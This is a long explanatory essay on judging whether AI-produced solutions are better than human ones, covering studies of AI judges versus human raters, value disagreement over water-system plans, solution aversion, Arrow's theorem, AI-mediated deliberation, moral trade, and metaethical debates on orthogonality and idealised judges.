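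To see how much of this came from the selection, He and colleagues replaced the AI judge with one of the three human raters and let the other two determine which summaries were disputed. The human judge led the other humans by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and by 0.39 on summaries of Python code. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Since an ordinary human rater had a larger lead than the AI, the AI's lead doesn't prove superhuman judgment.

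Some advantages remained. On the disputed commit messages, GPT-4 agreed with individual raters slightly more than they agreed with one another, and a system that combines several AI judges did well at rating code readability. But across all the items, the best AI judges from the original studies fell below the matched human baseline on every criterion, by 0.03 in one case and 0.30 in another. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

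Even with a fair baseline, measuring agreement with human ratings can't reveal a judge who is better than the humans. Suppose six programmers all give a commit message full marks, and an AI gives it a low mark because it noticed that the message's stated reason for the change is false. The AI is right, but its agreement score goes down. So the results from He and colleagues refute an argument that AI judges are superhuman, but they don't prove that the AI judged the software worse than people did.

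Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two experts who disagree can't both be completely right, while two who agree might both be right or both be wrong. For example, if two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 answers and disagree about 30, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one has made 15 or more. If they agree about all 100, each could have made anywhere from 0 to 100 mistakes. This reasoning works without an answer key, but it assumes that each question has a right answer, and there may not be one for whether a summary is "adequate".

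### When preference is the right standard

A high rating shows that people liked something, which may be all a couple needs to know when choosing a song for their wedding.

For most other work, a preference is useful only if it correlates with what makes the work good, and someone has to check that it does. Si and colleagues checked, and found that scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related in most cases. Among the AI's ideas, those that had excited reviewers most even tended to be somewhat less exciting afterwards. Reviewers' excitement about the proposals would have been little help in choosing which of these ideas to fund.

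How to check moral advice in a similar way depends partly on metaethics. Some antirealists think that good advice is advice the person would still endorse after learning the facts and thinking it over. They could ask the letter writers again a year later, which would be slow but straightforward. A moral realist would reply that people can be content for decades with wrong advice, as many slave owners presumably were. On that view, the ratings are evidence only if the raters are good moral judges, who are hard to identify. Raters with different values may also want different advice, which an average rating hides.

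If an editor mainly wants readers to like the column, these ratings are a reasonable basis for letting GPT-4o write it. But a reader deciding whether to tell a friend about an affair would need another reason to follow GPT-4o's advice.

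## How people with different values rank the same solutions

If half the readers of an advice column rate a reply 9 out of 10 and the other half rate it 1, the average is 5, a score no reader gave. Plans for a city can divide people just as sharply. Two residents may rank the same plans in opposite orders because they expect different results, because they care about different things, or because one of them would lose a job under one of the plans. A superintelligence could do a lot about differences in expectations, but it is less clear what it could do about differences in values or personal stakes.

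### Facts, values and interests

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls a presentation in which an engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AGI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want the streets torn up. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. Many poor countries also have armed water mafias, which profit by getting water cheaply in one place and charging people far too much for it in another.

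Most of these people are protecting their interests. A worker at the water authority could accept every forecast, think the new system would be better for the city, and still oppose it. The finance minister is harder to classify. He may think clinics matter more than pipes, which is a disagreement about values, or that the city could never repay the loan, which is a disagreement about facts. If he can honestly say that accepting the engineers' forecasts wouldn't change his mind, and that having nothing to lose personally wouldn't either, he probably has different values from the plan's supporters.

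Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have "no way of overcoming them". That seems too strong when the obstacle is people's interests. If a new system saves a city $40 million a year and 500 workers each lose $20,000 a year, the city can fully compensate the workers with $10 million a year and keep the other $30 million. An AI that found a way to lay pipes without digging up the streets would remove the business owners' objection. But the workers would have to trust the city to keep paying, and that trust depends more on the city's politicians than on the quality of the plan. The mafias would still oppose a better water supply, because they make their money from the shortage.

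Compensation also does little to resolve an objection based on values. Someone who believes towns should run their own water may find an offer of $20,000 insulting.

### The same scores, opposite rankings

Suppose several towns have to replace their water systems. Human planners propose that each town build and run its own. An AI system proposes one automated network for the whole district. Everyone accepts these scores out of 10:

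| | Growth | Equality | Local control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human plan | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| AI plan | 9 | 8 | 3 |

A doctor gives growth a weight of 0.5, equality 0.4 and local control 0.1. She scores the human plan at 5.3 and the AI plan at 8.0. A farmer who weights the same three values at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 scores the human plan at 7.1 and the AI plan at 4.6. Both did the arithmetic correctly and accept all the forecasts.

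If w is the weight on local control and the rest is split equally between growth and equality, the human plan scores 5 + 3w and the AI plan scores 8.5 − 5.5w. The scores are equal when w is 3.5/8.5, or about 0.41. Someone who gives local control 40% of the weight prefers the AI plan, while someone who gives it 43% prefers the human plan. These two people have almost identical values, so opposite verdicts don't show that people have opposite values.

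People with different values can also reach the same verdict. A second doctor might share the first one's weights but expect the AI plan to score only 3 for growth. She would give it 5.0 overall and prefer the human plan, like the farmer. A poll would count the two together, but better evidence about growth might change only her mind.

Now suppose the AI redesigns its network so that each town controls its own section, and the new plan scores 9, 8 and 8. It dominates the human plan, matching or beating it on every criterion. The doctor gives it 8.5 and the farmer gives it 8.1, so both now prefer it to the human plan.

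A third resident may still refuse the new plan because a machine wrote it. He might distrust the machine's forecasts, or be a planner worried about his job. But he might also think a community should write its own plans, even if they turn out worse. In that case human authorship is a fourth criterion for him, and by his standard the new plan doesn't dominate the old one.

If the human plan scores 10 for authorship and the AI's scores 0, and he weights the other criteria equally, he will prefer the human plan once authorship has more than about 19% of the weight. Above about 29%, he will prefer it even to an AI plan that scores 10 on every other criterion, so nothing the AI could learn about water would change his ranking. His neighbours may reasonably object, because the choice also affects their drinking water.

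### Disliking the solution and denying the problem

So far, the residents have settled the facts before applying their weights. In practice, people's values can also influence what they believe the facts are.

Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that people who believe in climate change are more likely to support climate policies, whether they are Democrats, independents or Republicans. This could be because accepting the problem leads people to accept the solution, but the researchers point out that people might also doubt the problem because they oppose the policies.

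In one experiment from Campbell and Kay's *Solution Aversion* (2014), described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

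Liberals showed a similar bias about crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws rather than tighter ones. So the bias isn't limited to conservatives or people who distrust science.

The three experiments that Duke Today describes had only 120 to 188 participants each, so later tests matter. Most of the results from those later tests support the original findings, but not all do.

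Brookfield (2016), in *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy*, gave 50 American students an article with two statistics about undocumented workers. Of those injured, 63% had received little or no care, and 40% of all undocumented workers reported that an employer had stolen wages from them. The students then read about either a strict or a lenient immigration policy and estimated both figures. Economically conservative students put the share of neglected injuries about 13 percentage points lower after reading about the lenient policy, but their estimates of wage theft showed no such effect. In a second study, of 243 people, conservatives who disliked the policy played down both harms. This is weaker evidence of cause because their dislike was not randomly assigned.

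*Not My Pandemic* (2021) reports an experiment with 438 participants. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the researchers highlighted government regulation, and liberals were less likely to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the researchers highlighted market-oriented solutions. Only the conservatives were clearly denying the problem, since a liberal can support a vaccine policy less without thinking the virus less dangerous. In *A New Journalism for a New Climate*, Thier (2023) found that the effect of news stories about government and business solutions on support for climate policy depended on readers' ideology, which also doesn't clearly show denial of the problem.

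Researchers have also tried to reduce the denial. *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* describes an experiment with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Participants were less divided over whether climate science was valid when they heard about geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) as a supplement to cutting emissions. Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, objected that the experiment's invented newspaper article presented geoengineering as certain to work and free of heavy costs. The article was misleading, which is a good reason not to copy the method, but this doesn't undermine the idea that people more readily accept that a problem is real when they find the proposed solution more welcome.

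A policy can also influence beliefs in less biased ways. In *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support*, people reported using the COVID-19 lockdown to judge how serious the threat was, presumably because governments don't take such strict measures against minor threats. But this kind of inference can't easily explain the climate change results, because proposing a strict policy should make the problem seem more serious. Distrust is a better alternative explanation. A Republican who reads a forecast next to a carbon tax proposal may suspect that whoever made the forecast wanted the tax.

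On either explanation, if an AI presents a diagnosis and a remedy together, people who dislike the remedy may also reject the diagnosis. The AI might do better to publish its forecasts first, or to offer several remedies that appeal to different people. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments used plans made by an AI.

### Raters who go on disagreeing

People with no obvious stake in the result also disagree. In *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a fixed panel of experts rated AI replies in open-ended conversations for how human they seemed. All the experts agreed on only about half of the replies.

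Unanimity is a strict test, because if three people each independently give the more common of two ratings 80% of the time, all three will agree only 52% of the time. But the disagreements also followed a pattern. Some were about style, such as length and tone, and others were about whether a reply should offer advice or take the topic further. A rater who cares about emotional support may find a brief reply cold, while one who cares about personal boundaries may find the same reply tactful.

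Lin, Gao and colleagues conclude that when two listeners disagree about whether a reply sounds natural, neither is wrong. Their automated judge therefore has to match the human ratings only where the experts agree, and elsewhere has to stay within the range of reasonable opinion. This seems right for tone, but the experts also disagreed about what the user was feeling. If the user was grieving, a rater who thought otherwise was mistaken. Treating every lasting disagreement as a difference in taste would count that mistake as a reasonable opinion.

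People may also be unable to explain their own standards. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) covers nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. The experts later described their backgrounds and how they chose their scores. The researchers used this information to modify a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that it would score proposals as each expert did.

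Giving the model the experts' stated criteria as well as information about their backgrounds made its imitation of seven of the nine experts worse. It improved the imitation of one and made no difference for the other. In the worst case, the share of proposals on which the model gave exactly the expert's score fell from 32% to 18%.

The experts may rely on experience they can't put into words. They may also have described tidier rules than they had used, since they answered the questions after scoring the proposals. Or the model, which is small and dates from 2024, may have been bad at applying written criteria. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who plans to ask residents how much weight they give to growth, equality and local control, because the farmer may sincerely answer 0.7 for local control and then choose the plan that gives him less of it.

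### Does agreement survive stronger optimisation?

People with very different values agree about many practical matters. Almost everyone wants clean water and fewer diseases, so a superintelligence that provided these could please nearly everybody. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this agreement will probably break down as technology gives people more power to pursue exactly what they want.

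Health and wealth are useful for many goals. Hedonists think a person's life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, while others think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Both groups want people to be healthy. But once everyone is healthy, hedonists might favour a life of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any wishes left to fulfil, and the others might consider that life poor. Forethought compares this to two people who set off from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

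A simple model shows when this happens. Each unit of resources spent on health is worth one point on both views, until 10 units have made everyone as healthy as possible. After that, each unit can go toward either pleasure, which is worth a point only on the hedonist view, or fulfilling wishes, which is worth a point only on the other view.

| Units available | Hedonist's score for the hedonist's favourite plan | Other view's score for that plan | Share of the other view's maximum |
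|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

With 8 units, the two sides want the same plan. With 100, the hedonist's favourite plan leaves the other side slightly better off than it was with 8, but gives it only a tenth of what it could have had.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that more pleasure and more fulfilled wishes are always worth having. If each stopped adding value after 10 units, 30 units would satisfy both views, and further progress would end the conflict instead of making it worse. Forethought accepts that some moral views would be this easy to satisfy, but it expects very rich people to spend more on whatever they never tire of, which might be helping others or collecting galaxies.

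Some of today's agreement may also depend on people having reasons to conform. Polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until the US government put intense pressure on it to give up the practice. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People who no longer needed to trade with their neighbours or fear them might conform less readily.

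But some of today's disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently. A superintelligence that could forecast those effects would bring them together, even as its power to act drove hedonists and their critics apart. Which effect would be larger probably depends on the problem. People in cities without clean water still have much to gain from better health, so the argument that this power divides people is a weak reason to expect conflict over their water supply. It is much more relevant to plans for redesigning human life.

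### Turning many rankings into one

The district can build only one water system, and a vote may not settle which one if residents rank the options differently. In this example, the AI's plan is back in its original form, and the options also include a cooperative plan that scores 1 for growth, 10 for equality and 7 for local control. Three residents each care equally about two of the criteria and ignore the third.

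| Resident and what they care about | Human plan | AI plan | Cooperative plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper (growth, local control) | 6.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Engineer (growth, equality) | 5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Nurse (equality, local control) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The shopkeeper and the nurse prefer the human plan to the AI plan. The shopkeeper and the engineer prefer the AI plan to the cooperative plan. But the engineer and the nurse prefer the cooperative plan to the human plan. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

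A cycle gives power to whoever sets the voting order. If the council first chooses between the human and AI plans, then between the winner and the cooperative plan, the cooperative plan wins. If it starts with the human and cooperative plans, the AI plan wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule solves this problem in general. Take a rule that turns every possible combination of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, the rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

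- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

For example, the council could award two points for each first place and one for each second place. All three plans would then get three points. Without the cooperative plan, the human plan would have beaten the AI plan by two votes to one. Adding the cooperative plan breaks the second condition, because it turns that lead into a tie even though nobody has changed their mind about the other two plans.

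Since this is a theorem, even a superintelligence couldn't find a rule that meets all three conditions. But the assumptions don't always hold. If people disagree only about how centralised the system should be, and each prefers plans closer to their own ideal, then majority voting can't produce a cycle when the number of voters is odd.

The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, not how strongly people feel. Adding up the residents' scores instead gives the AI plan 20 points and the others 18 each. However, this assumes that a point from the shopkeeper is worth the same as a point from the nurse, which their rankings can't show.

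A better plan can also end the cycle, even if the voting rule stays the same. The AI's redesigned network, with scores of 9, 8 and 8, beats the human plan by three votes to none, the cooperative plan by two to one, and the AI's original plan by two to none, with the engineer indifferent. Arrow's theorem still holds, but the council now has a plan that wins every pairwise vote.

Voting on facts is different from voting on values. If three engineers are each right 70% of the time about whether a pipe will burst, and they judge independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. A vote for equality over growth, however, may only record what people want. Forethought draws a similar distinction between giving everyone what they want and combining everyone's best guesses about what is right. Someone who believes in moral facts could see a vote on values as a set of guesses too, but would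 then have to ask whether the voters guess well.

### Asking a machine to mediate

A group doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of options. It can also look for a new proposal that its members would accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in the UK discussed divisive political questions through it:

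1. Each participant wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse.
3. Another model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose the best ones.
4. The participants criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The lead was modest, but language models have improved a great deal since.

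However, agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a plan. The shopkeeper, the engineer and the nurse could all endorse "the district needs reliable water, and every town should have a say" and still disagree about which system to build. Designing a machine to seek the widest approval favors general statements like this one. Arrow's theorem also applies to the machine's voting rule.

Later researchers have tried to preserve disagreement instead. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) used GPT-4o to produce a short list of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. They tried the method on people's ideas for improving a city and on reviews of medicines. A council would learn more from such a list than from a single bland statement, though it would still have to choose.

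### Trading instead of agreeing

People with different values can sometimes make a deal without agreeing on a ranking, which philosophers call moral trade. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing littering. Bob starts recycling in return for Annie not littering, and both think the world is better.

Compromise works best when people care about different things. Most people might want a pleasant and fairly ordinary future for our galaxy, while a utilitarian minority wants as much well-being as possible, wherever it is. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all other reachable galaxies, each side could get nearly everything it wanted. By contrast, two people who both think worship matters most but worship different gods may have little to offer each other, even though their values look more alike.

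The two sides could also look for something they both value. In the model with 100 units, the hedonist and the critic would each get 55 points if they split the 90 units left after health equally. If they instead used all 90 on a way of life worth 0.8 of a point per unit on both views, each would get 82. Anything worth more than half a point per unit on both views beats an equal split. A superintelligence might be very good at finding such compromises, and Forethought thinks it could also make contracts that nobody can break, so people wouldn't need to trust each other. That would solve the problem of the water workers who doubt that the city will keep paying them.

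People with different values can also threaten each other instead of trading. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been involved. Fukuyama's water mafias have similar power over a city when they use violence against anyone who gets in their way. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes matter more than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. It isn't confident that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

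A majority can also prevent a trade by banning something that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it. People can trade only if they have something to offer. Forethought points out that chickens can't organise or go on strike. In any deal about farming, their suffering will count only as much as someone making the deal cares about it.

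## Whether one standard is right for everyone

A deal about farming can satisfy everyone who makes it and still be wrong, if the suffering of chickens matters regardless of whether those people care about it. Whether anything matters in that way is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The answer affects what it means to call an AI's solution better, and whether a superintelligence could correct our values as well as our calculations.

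### What "better" means on each view

The doctor and the farmer in the water district accepted the same forecasts, but the doctor preferred the AI's network and the farmer preferred the human plan. If they are only reporting how the plans score on their own weights, both are right, and even Mackie would agree. But each may instead be claiming that the district morally ought to build the plan they prefer.

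| View | What "the AI's plan is better" does | Could the doctor and the farmer both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | States something that is true or false whatever anyone thinks | No |
| Error theory | Tries to state a moral fact, but there are none | No, both are mistaken |
| Relativism | States something that can be true for one person or group and false for another | Yes |
| Expressivism | Expresses support for the plan | Their attitudes conflict, but no independent fact decides between them |
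| Constructivism | States what a certain kind of reasoning would support | Kantians say no, and Humeans say possibly |

A realist thinks the farmer may be wrong about how much local control matters, and so may the rest of the district. This fits the way people talk, since "the AI's plan is better" sounds like an ordinary statement of fact. Enoch also argues from how people should handle disagreement. If one friend wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film, they should find a fair compromise. But if one wants to drown six kittens and the other objects, they shouldn't compromise by drowning three. So moral conflicts seem to be more than conflicts of preference. An antirealist can reply that moral conflicts are between attitudes of a special kind, since people who hate cruelty also hate compromising about it.

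Realists then have to explain how a fact could make demands on people regardless of what they want. Mackie thought that no fact could. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, sets out the usual reading of his argument, with moral obligations as the example:

1. If moral obligations exist, they are objectively prescriptive, because that is part of what "moral obligation" means.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.

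Therefore, moral obligations do not exist.

"Objectively prescriptive" means roughly that obligations give people reasons to act whatever their desires. On this reading, it is a mistake to call either the AI's plan or the human plan morally better, or even morally permissible, because nothing is objectively prescriptive. Some critics reject the first premise because they think people who use moral words aren't claiming anything so ambitious. Others reject the second because they see nothing strange about objective demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Lewis's suggestion that Mackie was right "strictly speaking", but that, loosely speaking, something can imperfectly deserve the name of value.

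Berker thinks the usual reading of Mackie is wrong. By Berker's count, in his famous chapter Mackie states his main thesis as "there are no objective values" 46 times, but never says that there are no *moral* values. On Berker's reading, Mackie believes that people create moral values through their goals and choices. The AI's plan could then be morally better, but only because of what people care about.

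Relativists think that the doctor's claim can be true for her while the farmer's is true for him. This is different from antirealism, though people often confuse the two. Someone who believes that different castes have different duties, and that this is just how the universe is, could be both a relativist and a realist. More often, relativists think moral facts depend on people's attitudes, much as the price of a diamond does. That allows moral truths without anything mysterious, but it makes moral progress hard to explain. If a slave owner's views were true for him and ours are true for us, the change from his views to ours is progress only by our standard.

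Expressivists think moral claims express attitudes rather than describe anything. A. J. Ayer compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. If the doctor is backing a plan rather than describing it, it makes sense that she also wants to build it. Expressivism would also explain why moral deference seems odd.

The main problem for expressivists is explaining how "better" works in logical arguments. Someone who hates the AI's plan can still say, "If the AI's plan is better, the council should build it," so the first half of that sentence can't be expressing support for the plan. Yet anyone who accepts the sentence and also accepts that the plan is better can conclude that the council should build it. This inference is valid only if "better" means the same thing in both premises. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem.

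Simon Blackburn's answer, quasi-realism, is an attempt to show that expressivists may talk just as realists do. They could even say that the AI's plan would still be better even if everybody disliked it. A realist and a quasi-realist could then sit on the same council for years without noticing that their views differ. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, the difference is that the quasi-realist denies that moral facts explain anything. A realist can hope that a superintelligence will come to believe a plan is better *because* it is better, but a quasi-realist cannot explain the belief that way.

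Constructivists agree with realists that there are moral truths but deny that these exist independently of our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) separates a Kantian version from a Humean one. Christine Korsgaard's Kantian argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them.
2. When they decide that a goal is worth pursuing, they give it value by choosing it.
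3. They must therefore value their own capacity to choose rationally, which Korsgaard calls their humanity.
4. To be consistent, they must value humanity in other people too.

Therefore, every rational agent has a reason to be moral.

Critics object to the third step because whatever makes value possible need not be valuable itself, just as oxygen makes fire possible without itself burning. Korsgaard replies that some principles are part of what makes something an agent, just as giving shelter is part of what makes something a house. Even if her reply succeeds, it may not settle the district's argument. It would rule out a plan that relied on deceiving the farmer, but it doesn't obviously show how to weigh growth against local control.

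On Sharon Street's Humean version, a person's reasons are whatever follows from what that person already values. This avoids Korsgaard's difficult steps, but Street accepts that we can imagine a perfectly consistent Caligula who values making people suffer, and that on her view he would have reason to torture them. James Lenman, another Humean, tries to exclude such cases by requiring people to deliberate together. But he presents this as a moral argument, so it may not persuade anyone who doesn't already care about deliberating with others.

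### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, such as making paperclips. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) defend a similar view in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, writing that intelligence in the AI researchers' sense implies nothing about honesty or modesty. They suspect that warm feelings about intelligence lead people to expect clever machines to be good. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had pointed out that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the pattern.

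*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, argues that intelligence includes the ability to tell better from worse. A system that improves itself must recognise better designs, and the essay claims that the same ability would have to work in ethics too. As an example, it says that anyone who studies the problem will find that hexagonal cells need less wall than square ones of the same area. This is true, though the saving is about 7%, not the 15% the essay gives. But hexagons are better only for someone who wants to use less wall, and the designer of a cruel prison might want that too.

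A stronger argument against Bostrom would be that a superintelligence would discover moral facts and then act on them. This argument requires more than moral realism. Some realists, called internalists, think that anyone who believes an act is wrong is thereby at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Externalists think that a person can believe an act is wrong and not care. If externalism is true, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and go on making paperclips. Even if internalism is true, the superintelligence's moral motive might be weaker than its other motives.

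Kantian constructivism conflicts with the orthogonality thesis more directly, because it implies that a fully rational agent must value humanity. The paperclip machine would then be reasoning badly, however good it was at engineering. Street's Caligula, on the other hand, is a human agent much like Bostrom's machine.

The thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict how a particular AI will turn out. An AI that learns from human writing may well pick up decent values. But those values would come from the writing and the training, so making the AI more intelligent wouldn't necessarily improve them.

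It is also unclear how any intelligence could improve its *final* values, the things it wants for their own sake. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) illustrates the problem using AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. AlphaZero learned to value its queen because having a queen usually helps it win, and it will give the queen up when that wins the game. To learn in the same way that winning was the wrong goal, it would need a further standard for judging winning, and that standard would then be its real final goal.

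The same regress arises if a superintelligence says that its values are better than ours. It may well be right by its own standard and wrong by ours. Anyone who brings in a third standard has to defend that one too.

There are a few ways to stop the regress. A realist can say that it ends with the moral facts, although people still need some way to find them. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values he has written down and sealed in an envelope. As the machine learns about Bostrom, it gets a better idea of what those values are, but its goal stays the same. If people likewise have values they don't fully understand, a superintelligence could help them find out what those values are. Petersen suggests building a complex final value out of many simpler ones, which resembles how people often revise their values. A woman who notices that loyalty to a friend has made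 her lie can adjust her view of loyalty or of honesty without consulting a master value, but someone else with the same two values might choose differently.

### Where human values came from

Human values may also be a poor standard for judging an AI's values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain why with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. If you believed that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discovered that someone had given you a pill designed to make you believe it, you would no longer have a good reason to hold the belief, though it could still be true (one species does grow wild there). In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Street thinks such a process is extremely unlikely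 to have led us to moral truths that exist independently of us.

Some of these arguments target only particular values, such as the desire for revenge or the preference for our own species. Suppose an AI ranks a farming plan last because it harms chickens, and people rank it first because they feel that chickens hardly matter. A debunker would ask whether people would feel this way even if chickens did matter. If they would, their feeling is weak evidence against the AI's ranking.

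The most ambitious debunking arguments target all our values at once. If they succeeded, we would have nothing to correct our values by. We couldn't even tell the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because the belief that it should is also one of our values. Dale and Saad consider these the least plausible debunking arguments, because rejecting them may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs. Other critics say the same reasoning would undermine too many of our non-moral beliefs.

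Street concludes instead that moral truths depend on our attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. If she is right, it is no coincidence that our values fit those truths, and her argument gives us a reason to reject moral realism but not our values.

None of this gives an AI's values an advantage over human ones, since training on human ratings is no more obviously a guide to independent moral truth than natural selection is.

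### Asking an idealised judge

If people's present values are unreliable, we could ask what an imaginary, better judge would say. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed an ideal observer who is omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate. On his theory, the AI's plan is better if such an observer would favour it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should care what this observer favours. Drunken Vikings might cheer the same plan, and medieval samurai might find it dishonourable. We need a reason to care about the observer's reaction and ignore theirs, and calling the observer's reaction "moral" doesn't supply one.

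Full-information theories address this by making the judge an improved version of the person whose values are in question. A man about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin has an obvious reason to care what he would want if he knew. But different people then have different judges. The farmer's fully informed self might still care more about local control than the doctor's does.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. It would let people correct mistakes they don't yet know about, and nobody would have to write down the right values in advance. But the AI could do little if the wishes didn't agree.

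David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single idealised judge could know what every possible life is like. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish, for example, may be not knowing about the alternatives, and a judge who has experienced hundreds of other lives can't have that experience. It wouldn't help for the judge to live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end, because the judge would then be remembering the Amish life as someone who knows the alternatives.

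Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that anyone able to take in that much information would have to be a very different person, whose preferences might have no authority over the original. In Peter Railton's version of the theory, the standard is what the informed self would want the *ordinary* self to want, which deals with part of this worry. In Railton's example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make him worse, but his informed self would want him to want clear fluids. This advice has obvious authority for him because both selves care about his recovery. It would have less authority if the informed self had stopped caring about his health.

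In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why an antirealist would want to improve the judge. People check the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, a realist can improve a judge so that they track the moral facts better. But if a person's attitudes create value, it is hard to see what the improvement is for.

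Sobel replied that people want things as they really are. If a man wants gin but his glass holds something else, he isn't in favour of what is in the glass, and telling him what it contains helps him to have an attitude towards the actual drink. Similarly, even if a tomato is red only because of how it looks to people, that means how it looks in good light, not under a green lamp. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, was not satisfied with Sobel's reply. The reply seems to work well for factual mistakes. It works less well for other improvements theorists like to add, such as making the judge more impartial or empathetic, because those look like values the theorist already holds.

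The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the related question of which improvements count. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, and can't explain why in terms ordinary Joe could follow. Ordinary Joe would rather have happy puppies. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something wonderful or has gone wrong, and if there are no independent moral facts, it's unclear what the difference would be.

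Smaller changes raise the same problem. Suppose a novel that contains no false statements turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist's idealised self will probably be an egoist if it has read the novel and an altruist if it hasn't. She can use her present attitudes to decide whether her idealised self should read it, but those attitudes may be confused. Using her idealised attitudes is circular, because she would first have to know which idealised self to consult.

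One reply is that the choice of procedure may not matter much. Perhaps nearly all of a person's plausible idealised selves agree that torturing cats is bad and that eating bricks is pointless, which would be enough to rule out many terrible plans. Another reply is to improve the judge in small steps, starting with sleep and better information, and let each version approve the next. Carlsmith has some sympathy with both replies but thinks that people ultimately have to choose whether to listen to these imaginary advisers. In the water district, then, an AI could report what a thousand idealised farmers would say, but the real farmer would still have to decide how much that mattered to him.

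### Whether reflection would bring people together

If everyone's idealised selves agreed, nobody would have to choose between them. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such agreement is unlikely, whether or not there are moral facts.

If realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very strange, because nothing guarantees that it is close to what they already want. If externalism is right, people might learn the truth and carry on as before, as many do when they accept that they should give more to charity. If internalism is right, they might avoid learning it in case it moved them to act against their own interests. An AI could explain its reasoning, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

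People may not want to know what they would think after a million years of reflection. A man might buy his wife a birthday present even if he suspects that a wiser version of himself would spend the money on strangers. Politicians mostly choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers the same way.
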